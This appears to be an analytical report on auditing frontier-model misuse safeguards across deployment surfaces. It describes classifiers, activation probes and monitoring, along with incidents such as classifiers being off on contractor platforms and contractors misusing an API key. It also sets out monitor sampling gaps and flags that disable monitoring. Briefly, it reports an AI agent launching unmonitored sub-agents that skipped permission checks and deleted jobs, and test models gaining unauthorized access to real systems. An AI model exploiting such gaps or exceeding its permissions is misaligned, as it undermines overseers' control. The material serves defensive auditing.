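# Checking a frontier model's safeguards on every deployment surface

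## What a deployment surface is and where each safeguard acts

A deployment surface is any channel through which a person or program can get output from an AI model, whether or not anyone sells it as a product. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have many deployment surfaces. The public talks to Anthropic's Claude models in the company's app, Claude.ai. Programmers reach the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Cloud companies offer frontier models on their platforms, and downstream developers (companies that build products on another company's model) put them in tutoring apps, search tools and customer service.

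Some surfaces are less visible. A fine-tuning interface lets customers train a hosted model further on their own data or reward signal without receiving its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Trusted access gives vetted users, such as a vaccine laboratory, a version of the model with some safeguards reduced or removed. Contractors who rate answers for training and outside testers who examine the model before release also get output from it.

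A safeguard is any measure that makes it harder to get harmful help from a model, including training, instructions, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Most of the public detail on safeguards concerns chemical and biological weapons, and much of it comes from Anthropic. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers models that might significantly help people with a basic technical education to make such weapons. The company expects these people to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Its main worry is therefore the universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that gets past the safeguards for most questions in a harmful domain.

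### One request, from the user to the model and back

When someone types a question about a dangerous virus into a chat app, access control acts before the model receives the question. The operator checks the account or API key behind the request, and often the country it comes from. This check also determines which safeguards apply. In an October 2024 plan, Anthropic made access control the first of four layers, with standard safeguards for Claude.ai and the API and adjusted ones for vetted partners. The company has since rewritten its policies several times, but its current Frontier Safety Roadmap still combines classifiers with access controls for exempted users.

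Next, the app puts a system prompt before the question. This is a set of instructions from whoever builds the application, and it might set the tone, the subject and a list of things the model should not discuss. A safeguard that consists only of such instructions is a prompt-level protection, and it is lost when someone else writes the prompt.

The request may then go to a blocking classifier, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs as they occur and stops those it classifies as harmful. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Anthropic acknowledged that similar research could also lead to better vaccines, which shows why such requests are hard to judge.

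If the request gets through, the main model begins to answer, and its trained refusal may take effect. This is a learned tendency to decline harmful requests, stored in the model's weights. Developers create it by training the model on examples of refusals and by rewarding the answers that human or AI raters prefer. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer, so rewording a request can change the result.

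A classifier also checks the answer as the model writes it, and only what passes reaches the user. If the operator has stored the conversation, software or people can review it later for misuse, which is called offline monitoring. Any misuse they find can lead to account enforcement, such as a warning, a suspension or, in severe cases, a report to the police.

### How a blocking classifier works

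Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote example questions and answers for each category. The team varied these by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, then used them to train one language model to judge inputs and another to judge outputs.

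The output classifier's task is harder because chat apps display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a check on the finished text would come too late. The classifier instead gives a new score at every token (a word or a fragment of one). The score estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, given the text so far. For an answer of T tokens, with y = 1 if the full text is harmful, this probability is p(y = 1 | first k tokens) for each k from 1 to T. When the score exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the stream. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also cuts off more harmless ones.

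Separate checks on inputs and outputs can miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. This took about 50% more computation than the older system, so they added a first stage that uses little computation.

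That first stage is an activation probe: a simple weighted sum of the intermediate numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. It costs almost nothing to run. In the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens everything and passes on only the exchanges that score above a threshold, about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial. A separate language model then examines those, and the system combines the two results:

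final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's training labels describe whole exchanges, but a harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph, which is a problem for any scheme that scores unfinished text. Naive training would push the score for such a paragraph towards one half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's raw score there and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions that look harmless then have little effect on the training loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless text increases it greatly. The team also averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word does not stop an answer.

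According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has a similar arrangement. A fast filter flags sensitive topics, and a classifier that uses more compute runs only on the content it flags.

A classifier's verdict only helps if the surrounding software acts on it. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked. A programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. Someone checking a surface therefore has to test the whole path a request takes, not only the classifier.

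### Why a classifier can outlast trained refusal

A model's trained refusals depend on its weights, so anything that changes the weights can change the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo them. A separate classifier has its own weights, which a customer's training run doesn't change, and it checks text the same way whichever version of the model wrote it. As long as the host runs the classifier on every request, it can still stop harmful answers from a model that no longer refuses.

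The activation probe is an exception because it reads the guarded model's internal activations, which shift when the weights change. The Frontier Model Forum says that probes generally need retraining for each new model version. In the design for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the separate classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe selects, so a probe that no longer fits a fine-tuned model could keep harmful exchanges from reaching the classifier. This risk is an inference from the design, not a measured result, but a developer that guards fine-tuned models this way would need to rule it out.

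A classifier also protects only the copies of a model that run behind it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier, which is why Anthropic's 2025 report lists theft of the weights as one route to misuse.

### What offline monitoring adds

Blocking has to be fast and use little compute, because users are waiting. Offline monitoring doesn't have these limits, so it can use larger models and look at more context. In Anthropic's 2024 plan, a small model scans stored conversations and, if anything looks suspicious, triggers a closer analysis by a stronger model. People can then take over. The Frontier Model Forum reports that authorized Microsoft employees assess flagged content on the Azure OpenAI Service when a case is complex or the automated system is not confident enough.

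The review starts after the user already has the answer, but it lets reviewers find patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as a project split into innocent-looking steps or spread over several accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) presents cases of misuse from December 2025 through August 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company looked over 30 days of activity and identified about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning biological content. It blocked multiple accounts, though it could not be certain that the researchers intended harm.

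All of this depends on logged traffic. Without it, reviewers have nothing to examine, and account enforcement loses its main source of leads.

### A rule that disappears

Prompt-level protection is the easiest safeguard to overestimate. In a hypothetical case, a company builds a chemistry tutor on another firm's model. The tutor's system prompt includes the line "Do not explain how to make toxic substances; refer the student to a teacher." A tester sends the tutor twenty questions it should refuse, and it refuses them all. The block rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful test requests that a surface's safeguards stop, is 100%.

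The tester then sends the same twenty questions to the same model through the API, with no system prompt. The rule no longer applies, because it was only in the text that the app added. Suppose trained refusal and the model developer's classifiers now stop twelve of the twenty questions, a block rate of 60%. The other eight were blocked in the app only because of one sentence, which any API customer can leave out.

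The tester could have found the difference with a single probe prompt, a test request that a working safeguard is known to block (unrelated to an activation probe). One of the eight questions would have worked.

Model developers can make the same mistake with their own surfaces. Anthropic's 2024 plan allowed for changing the model's prompting as a stopgap when engineers could not patch a new jailbreak immediately. Such a change protects only the surfaces where the developer itself inserts the prompt text.

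### Which safeguards hold on which surface

In the table below, "default" means the safeguard operates on that surface unless the developer turns it off. "Other party" means it operates only if whoever runs the channel sets it up and keeps it on. That party is a cloud provider, a downstream developer, a fine-tuning host, a contractor firm, a testing organization or a separate team at the developer. "User" means the person sending the requests can remove it.

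| Surface | Rules in the system prompt | Trained refusal | Blocking classifiers | Offline monitoring | Account enforcement | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Default | Default | Default | Default | Default | Default |
| API | User | Default | Default | Default | Default | Default |
| Cloud platform | User | Default | Other party | Other party | Other party | Other party |
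| Downstream product | Other party | Default | Other party | Other party | Other party | Other party |
| Fine-tuned model | User | User | Other party | Other party | Other party | Other party |
| Trusted access | User | Default | User, after vetting | Default | Default | Default |
| Contractors and testers | Other party | Default | Other party | Other party | Other party | Other party |

The cloud row is the least certain. Anthropic's policy requires it to document how its models meet the standard even in a partner's environment that "may have a different set of safeguards", but the company keeps that documentation confidential. The downstream row depends on how a product reaches the model. Requests from a product that calls the developer's API pass through the API's classifiers, while a product built on a cloud platform gets whatever safeguards run on that platform.

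The "Default" entries in the last two rows may also have exceptions. Anthropic's exemptions for trusted users apply to the classifiers, but the Frontier Model Forum mentions that a developer might give safety researchers a version with reduced refusal training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, mentions outside organizations that test unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards. The company has asked all of these organizations to follow a list of precautions.

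Even for the surfaces in the top rows, a developer's statements may cover less than they seem to. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes its tools for detecting child sexual abuse material as running on "first-party services", so it is unclear which of them run on a partner's platform.

### Misuse moves to the weakest surface

The share of harmful test requests blocked, averaged over all of a developer's traffic, is a useful measure of protection against accidental or impulsive misuse, since most people use whatever surface is in front of them. It is a poor measure of protection against someone who is looking for a way in. Suppose the main surfaces carry 99.9% of traffic and block 98% of harmful test requests, while a forgotten surface carries the other 0.1% and blocks none. The traffic-weighted average is 97.9%, almost the same as the rate on the main surfaces, but anyone who can reach the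 forgotten surface can make harmful requests there without being blocked.

Such a surface gives its users roughly what a universal jailbreak would. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said that if its output classifiers went down and harmful queries got answers, it would treat the outage as somewhat akin to a period with a universal jailbreak in circulation, "although worse". It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in every five to ten. A surface that stays open for months is a much larger exposure, particularly if the misuse takes weeks of questions.

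The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's blocking classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months. One setting switched off both blocking and logging, so two layers that were supposed to back each other up failed together. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, so the case is evidence that gaps of this size occur, but not that attackers find them. There is some evidence that determined users look for ways around controls. Scripps News reports that scientists in Anthropic's case studies bypassed its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work.

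The "weakest" surface should mean the one where getting in and then getting an answer takes the least total effort, because that surface sets the real level of protection. It may not be the surface with the lowest block rate. A trusted user may face no classifier, for example, but an impostor would have to pass the vetting or steal a key. Anthropic judged in 2025 that its vetting, its monitoring and the security it requires of these users made this unlikely. Nobody can work out the total effort for a surface that is missing from the list.

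## Listing every surface, including those that are not products

A model's surfaces include the app, the API and the cloud platforms, but also channels that exist only for the developer's own work, such as those for contractors, outside testers and the company's engineers. A list based on the products the developer sells will leave out these channels, and the team responsible for safeguards may not know about all of them.

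Anthropic ran into this problem with its Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of the catastrophic risks from its own models. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, considered all of the company's models, including those it ran only internally, and listed every Claude model by release date in an appendix. But it missed the company's human feedback platforms, which tens of thousands of people were using. The next edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as The Next Web reports.

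### The gap on the human feedback platforms

Contractors use human feedback platforms to chat with a model and rate its answers, so that the developer can use the ratings in training. Anthropic deployed its first models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from these platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

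The cause was a configuration flag, a setting on a request that changes how the software handles it. Anthropic had meant it for internal use only. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so traffic that the classifiers would have flagged "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Transcripts of the conversations survived, but without log entries, no one had a reason to reread them.

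"Internal" also poorly described the people involved, who were contractors vetted by outside vendors. Many of those vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 ...", Anthropic's term for people with limited resources who want to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. By contrast, Anthropic manually vets the customers it exempts from its classifiers. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have found a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers try to get harmful answers out of a model so that the developer can fix the weakness, so their employer expects them to ask dangerous questions.

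The gap opened in the same month that the safeguards first went live, so the classifier had never worked on these platforms. A single check in May 2025 could have found the problem.

### What a review of old transcripts can establish

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but found a handful of conversations that could serve either legitimate research or harm.

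This is fairly good evidence against clumsy, sustained misuse. The kind of misuse that worries Anthropic most takes weeks of questions, so it would leave many transcripts for the reviewing model to catch. If someone had 20 harmful conversations and the model had only a 30% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Anthropic also points out that most of the actual conversations were short, and it thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

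However, the calculation assumes that each conversation has an independent chance of detection. Someone who disguises one question well will probably disguise the others in the same way. The model also looked for harm in what people wrote, and an innocent-looking question can produce a dangerous answer. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, the review covered retained transcripts, so it could not include conversations Anthropic hadn't kept.

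The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the review. If a red-teaming job was the easiest way in, a malicious contractor's questions would look like assigned work, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. If K of the 378 were in fact concerning, the probability that a random sample of 30 contains none of them is

P(none found) = C(378 − K, 30) / C(378, 30)

where C(n, 30) is the number of ways to choose 30 items from n. For K = 34, this comes to about 5%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that fewer than about one in eleven of the flagged red-teaming transcripts were concerning. It can't show that there were none, and a single determined person might account for only a few. Reading the other 348 would have been a modest amount of work next to a search through 133 million exchanges.

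The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that someone planning an attack might be stuck on just one or two problems, in which case a single good answer in a short conversation could make a large difference. If that's right, the shortness of the conversations is less reassuring than Anthropic suggests. No outside reviewer has checked the findings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of Risk Reports, but it has not requested one.

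### The revised February rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed for its stronger models included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of exempt users, but neither applied to the human feedback platforms at the time. In August, the company raised its assessment of the February risk to "low".

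(This is separate from the better-known change in the August report, which raised the current rating for misaligned behavior by the models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed that change to incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

It's hard to say how large the revision is because, as thezvi notes, the labels don't seem to have strict definitions. Anthropic had no evidence that anyone had come to harm, but it made the revision because finding one gap of this kind made it think that there were more likely to be others it doesn't know about. That seems right, since a process that overlooked a channel with 50,000 users for eleven months has probably overlooked smaller ones. thezvi thinks that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used a gap like this instead of a jailbreak.

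Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may have better inventories, may not have looked for gaps, or may not have disclosed what they found.

### The API key that reached Mythos Preview

A second incident also involved vendors. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed, after an outside tip, that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. They used it to access models unrelated to their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the company was holding back from general release.

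The access path stayed open for several weeks. Mythos Preview was reachable for roughly two of them, and it ran without biological classifiers in blocking mode. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, or breach the company's core networks.

Ninety minutes is a quick response to the tip, but for weeks before it, Anthropic's own systems had apparently not raised an alarm that led anyone to shut the path. Anthropic later reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. Thezvi agrees that biological misuse is unlikely and worries more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model.

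Press reports in April 2026 also described unauthorized access to Mythos through a vendor. This may well be the same event as the API key incident, since the month, the model and the route all match. But The Next Web, rud.is and thezvi all describe the API key incident without linking it to those reports, and there could have been two separate breaches through poorly controlled vendors.

### Building the list from the servers outward

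Every answer from a model comes from a computer that has loaded the model's weights, so the services that run the model are a better starting point for the inventory than the product list. Someone who finds all of those services, and then every system that can send requests to them, will find the human feedback platform even if nobody thinks of it as a product.

Developers already have tools for this kind of search. In its October 2024 security plans, Anthropic said it would build a software inventory through automated scanning and monitor it regularly. It also planned to require engineers to define all new production infrastructure in code and have the security team review changes. These measures were meant to protect software and weights, but the same records can also show where models run. For example, a scan of the code could list each place that starts a copy of a model or forwards requests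 to one. Research clusters need the same measures, since a rule about "production" infrastructure may not cover them.

The next source is credentials, which include API keys, employee logins and the accounts that programs use to identify themselves. The inventory should show which models each credential can reach. A description such as "labeling vendor, project 12" only gives the intended use, so whoever compiles the list should test the credential against every model. Testing the vendors' keys would have exposed the problem in the second incident if it had found a key that gave access to Mythos Preview. It would not have found the flaw that let contractors take the key, which is a job for ordinary security testing, but a key limited to the contractors' assigned models would have been much less useful to them.

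Next, engineers need to search the code for every configuration flag that can weaken a safeguard, find out where each one is on, and work out everything else it does. This step would have caught the human feedback gap most directly. A search for settings that disable the classifiers would have turned up the internal-use flag, and a list of the traffic carrying it would have included the vendor platforms. Reading the code that the flag controls would have shown that it also turned off logging.

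Such switches exist elsewhere too. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that there are some simple ways to disable its monitoring of internal model use. A staff member from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Thezvi suggests that turning off a monitor should set off a loud alarm. The alarm has to run in a separate system that the flag can't switch off.

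Developers can use contracts and purchasing records to find surfaces that a scan of their own systems can't reach, such as models on a partner's servers and the environments where outside organizations run tests. These test environments can be risky even when safeguards are off for a good reason. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models deliberately run without cyber safeguards for evaluations had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because a third party had misconfigured its test environment. An inventory entry for that environment would need to include whether the model could reach the internet, and someone would need to verify this.

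### What to record for each surface

A useful entry has to be specific enough for someone else to check. These are the main fields, with examples of answers that ought to prompt a further question:

| Field | What to record | Answer that needs follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and any changes to its refusal training | "The latest model" |
| Access | How many people and programs, who vetted them, which credentials they use | "Internal" |
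| Safeguards | Each one separately: on, off or unknown, the share of traffic it covers, and the date of the last test | "Standard safeguards" |
| Logs | Who holds them, for how long, and whether they include classifier results | "The vendor has them" |
| Owner | A named person who approves changes and keeps the entry correct | A team that has since disbanded |

A model's name is not enough to fill in the safeguards field. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader classifier coverage. Anthropic's February report has separate sections on a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and on Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Listing such variants under one heading would hide the differences that matter most for misuse.

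For monitoring, the entry should give a percentage, because "on" can mean very different things. According to rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors for internal traffic examines 25% of the potentially impactful actions that models take through common coding tools. It examines only 0.2% of other internal API traffic in which a model uses tools, and 0.02% of everything else, inconsistently. These monitors look mainly for bad behavior by the models themselves, but the arithmetic is the same for misuse by people. If a monitor samples a share s of exchanges at random, the chance that it sees at least one of n harmful exchanges is

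P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a monitor samples 25% of exchanges, three harmful exchanges give it a better than even chance of sampling at least one. If it samples 0.2%, a hundred harmful exchanges give it only an 18% chance, and it takes about 347 to reach one half. The monitor must also recognize the sampled exchange as harmful. A developer may have good reasons to sample lightly on some surfaces, since monitoring takes money and computation, but it should not treat 0.2% coverage as equivalent to full coverage when comparing surfaces.

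The logs field shows what a developer can review after it discovers a gap. Anthropic could review the contractors' conversations only because it had kept the transcripts. It is now moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because it has caught some attacks only by looking across many requests over time. But a 30-day limit would let a developer review less than a tenth of an eleven-month gap. Keeping data longer reduces customers' privacy, so finding gaps sooner is the better protection.

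A different failure in the August report shows why each entry in the inventory needs an owner. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) an open-ended job on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how people noticed. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. An owner with a duty to review the entry might have found the old instructions first. The inventory also has to list programs that can start other programs, since each new agent may run under different safeguards from those on the original request.

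The finished list is sensitive because an attacker could use it to choose where to attack. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public report so that they would not end up in search results or training data. A developer can publish the kinds of surfaces it checks and the number of gaps it finds, and limit the detailed entries to the people who need them.

### Comparing the list with the traffic

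A list that people compile from scans and contracts will still have omissions, so the next step is to compare it with what the servers actually do. The servers can count all the output they generate, and the inventory should account for all of it:

unexplained output = total output − output from listed surfaces

If the result is well above zero, a surface is missing from the list. The contractors' 133 million exchanges work out to about 400,000 a day, which would stand out if the list omitted the platforms. But Anthropic knew the platforms existed and mistakenly left them out of its risk assessment. Comparing totals would not catch that mistake if another team's list already included them.

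A second comparison would have caught it. For each surface, the developer can calculate

share screened = requests with a classifier result ÷ requests served

On a surface where the classifier should check every request, the share of requests with a classifier result should be 100%. On the human feedback platforms, it would have been zero. The count of requests has to come from the servers, and the classifier has to record a result for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Otherwise, a day when the classifier was off would look the same in the logs as a day with no harmful requests.

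The empty classifier log was another clue that something was wrong. Red-teamers were deliberately asking for harmful content on these platforms, and Sonnet 5 later flagged 378 transcripts from their exercises. That many attacks should have triggered a steady stream of classifier alerts, so anyone who knew what the contractors were doing could have spotted the problem. Sending one probe prompt through the platform would have shown within minutes whether the classifiers were working.

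Totals are less useful for the API key incident, because a few people's requests are hard to notice in a large company's traffic. The developer would instead have to check which models each key called and whether its holder had a reason to use them. This check might have stopped the contractors on the first day, since the first request to Mythos Preview from a labeling vendor's key would have been enough to trigger an alert. But if the key's rightful holder also used Mythos Preview, the request would have looked normal, and the developer would have needed other signs, such as an unfamiliar location or an unusual volume of requests.

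Someone also has to review the test results. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar wrote that the earliest of the incidents in outside test environments occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Although the records had been there throughout, Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts only on July 23, two days after OpenAI reported a similar failure.

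The best time to repeat the comparison is when a new model or safeguard goes live, before anyone outside the responsible team gets access. The human feedback gap dates from the launch of the classifiers. The contractors' access path was open before Mythos Preview became reachable through it, so an entry that was accurate before that change understated the danger afterward. For a few days after Fable 5 launched, a bug on one surface weakened a defense that shortens the model's intermediate text to make distillation harder. New vendors and changes to shared configuration also call for a new check, and surfaces where nothing seems to have changed should be checked on a fixed schedule.

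## Deciding what protection each surface must have

An inventory shows which safeguards run on each surface, but the developer also needs a written requirement to compare each entry with, to judge whether those safeguards are enough. The developer can require identical safeguards on every surface, or allow different ones where it can show that they make misuse equally hard.

Developers mix these approaches. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. Safeguards strict enough for the general public would block much of what these customers need it for. The developer still has to decide how much evidence it wants before it accepts looser safeguards for vetted customers.

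### The case for identical safeguards

Identical safeguards are easy to check. An engineer can look up whether a cloud platform runs the same classifier version at the same threshold as the API, and nobody has to judge whether a background check on users makes up for a missing filter. Attackers also have less to gain from switching surfaces. Finally, identical safeguards avoid exceptions, which can spread further than intended, as happened with the internal-use setting behind Anthropic's contractor gap.

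However, the same safeguard can protect two surfaces unequally. An activation probe may no longer fit a model that a customer has fine-tuned, and a partner's software may keep displaying an answer after the classifier has flagged it. Classifiers described as the same may also differ. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic warned that its deployed classifiers were smaller than those in its public red-teaming challenge and that it had aimed for fewer false alarms. The deployed system might therefore be less robust than the challenge results implied.

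A uniform rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as a vaccine laboratory's questions about a dangerous virus. And some partners may be unable to run the developer's classifier on their own servers.

A developer can show that two surfaces have identical protection without making assumptions about who uses them. The developer needs matching versions and settings, the same results from the same test requests, and proof that the software stops an answer when the classifier flags it.

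### The case for equivalent protection

The argument for allowing differences is that the danger of a surface depends partly on who can reach it. For one type of attacker, a simple way to set this out is

chance of success = chance of getting access × chance of getting the answers × chance of finishing before anyone intervenes

Suppose anyone can open an API account, 2% of serious attackers can get past the classifiers for long enough, and monitoring stops half of those in time. A serious attacker's chance of success is 1 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. Now suppose a trusted-access surface has no classifiers, but its vetting admits 2% of impostors and monitoring again stops half of those who get in. The chance is 0.02 × 1 × 0.5, which is also 1%.

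The vetting figure is mostly a guess, because a developer can't easily test a vetting process with thousands of realistic impostors the way it can test a classifier with thousands of requests. If the vetting actually admits 10% of impostors, the trusted surface is five times as dangerous as the API. The factors can also fail together, for instance when one setting turns off both blocking and logging. The answer changes with the attacker too, because a malicious employee of an approved laboratory has already passed the vetting.

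According to Anthropic's 2025 report, nobody can yet quantify the risk of catastrophic misuse with confidence. The formula is therefore more useful for finding the weak step in an argument than for estimating that risk.

A claim of equivalence needs something like a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". Its guidelines are for training runs, but the same kind of document would also work for a deployment surface. It should specify the attacker, the control that replaces each missing safeguard, the test of that control, and the conditions that would end the exception.

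This is much more work than comparing two configurations, and mistakes are harder for outsiders to notice. It therefore makes sense to require identical safeguards by default and to have anyone who wants an exception prove that it is justified.

### Anthropic's standard of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gave an unusually explicit version of the equivalence approach. Its ASL-3 Deployment Standard, the basis of the 2025 safeguards report, required systems open to the general public to withstand red-teaming. Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe.

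Anthropic could reduce safeguards for trusted users only if it showed that other controls would "provide equivalent levels of assurance". The policy's examples were vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response. Anthropic also had to document how models in a partner's environment would meet all the same criteria, even if the partner's safeguards differed.

In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic wrote that a model might be unable to pass the red-teaming tests if untrusted users had "unmoderated fine-tuning access", because fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to bypass or remove. This nearly rules out giving untrusted users such access, but it leaves room for a fine-tuning service that screens its customers or their training data.

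If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard right away, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. These might include blocking responses, using a less capable model for one subject, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one. The same options would work for a single surface, such as a partner platform that can't yet run the classifiers.

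In the safeguards report from the same month, Anthropic added plans to inventory its deployed models across surfaces and assess whether it could still provide classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and a rapid response on each. It also planned ongoing tests of whether safeguards performed consistently across products. The officer would consider all these factors before the company launched a new model, put an existing one on a new product surface, or offered a new form of access such as fine-tuning. If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its safety argument, the officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

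These plans are sensible, but the human feedback platforms still had no classifiers from that month on. One weakness is that the officer only had to "consider" the factors, and the report did not require a successful test request on every surface before launch.

Another weakness is that Anthropic read the standard as requiring significant obstacles only on the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that the standard could also be read as covering every path. The narrower reading is reasonable for unusual kinds of weapons but risky for deployment surfaces. A little-used surface may look like an unlikely path only because few people have heard of it.

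### Evidence that outsiders can't see

An appendix to Anthropic's 2025 report matches each part of the standard with the relevant evidence. The entry for third-party environments states only that the company documented this internally and did not share it "for confidentiality reasons". Readers therefore can't find out which partners run the classifiers, who can switch them off, or whether anyone has tested them.

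Some of this has to stay private, for the same reason as a detailed inventory, and contracts may also forbid disclosure. But Anthropic could publish the number of partner platforms, the share of them on which classifiers check every request, and the date of the last test without naming any partner. Currently, readers can't tell from the entry whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. This matters more for equivalent protection than for identical protection, because a customer of two platforms can compare their behavior but can't evaluate a private argument about vetting and monitoring.

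Outside reviewers who agree to keep secrets are a possible compromise. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can access source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation when an evaluation requires it. That would be enough to examine a claim of equivalence. However, the assignments ITPro describes concern the models' alignment, training and behavior monitoring, and none compares the misuse safeguards on partners' platforms.

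### What Anthropic's current policy keeps

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest version on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November. It commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls for exempt users, red-teaming, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and monitoring for jailbreaks in circulation. The Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships.

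But the policy no longer has separate criteria for third-party environments or fine-tuning. Anthropic says it has found lists of specific controls too rigid for future capability levels and prefers to define what a developer should be able to argue. The commitment to maintain existing protections presumably extends to partners, but the policy doesn't list the surfaces where each protection must run.

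The new policy relies more on disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes the safeguards for each model in scope and any noteworthy departures, including temporary ones, from the safeguards it described earlier. This requirement has already been useful, since Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap in one of these reports. The policy requires outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers models that have reached a high threshold for automating AI research. The reviewers would receive a version with only legally necessary redactions.

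The wording still leaves a gap for surfaces that aren't products. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument about misuse through "product surfaces" and through theft of the model's weights. Neither category covers a contractor who asks a dangerous question on a rating platform. The recommendations cover contractors and less restricted internal tools only at the threshold for automated research. Contractors could use capable models long before that threshold, so a requirement for biological misuse should cover them now.

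### How other developers handle the same points

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the kinds of safeguards OpenAI expects to need and how it will confirm that they are sufficient. When it introduced this version, OpenAI said it would describe the safeguards and the evidence for them in Safeguards Reports. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports and recommends to the company's leadership whether to deploy. Each review covers a deployment, which can include an API, but the framework seems to have no equivalent of Anthropic's former criterion for partners' environments.

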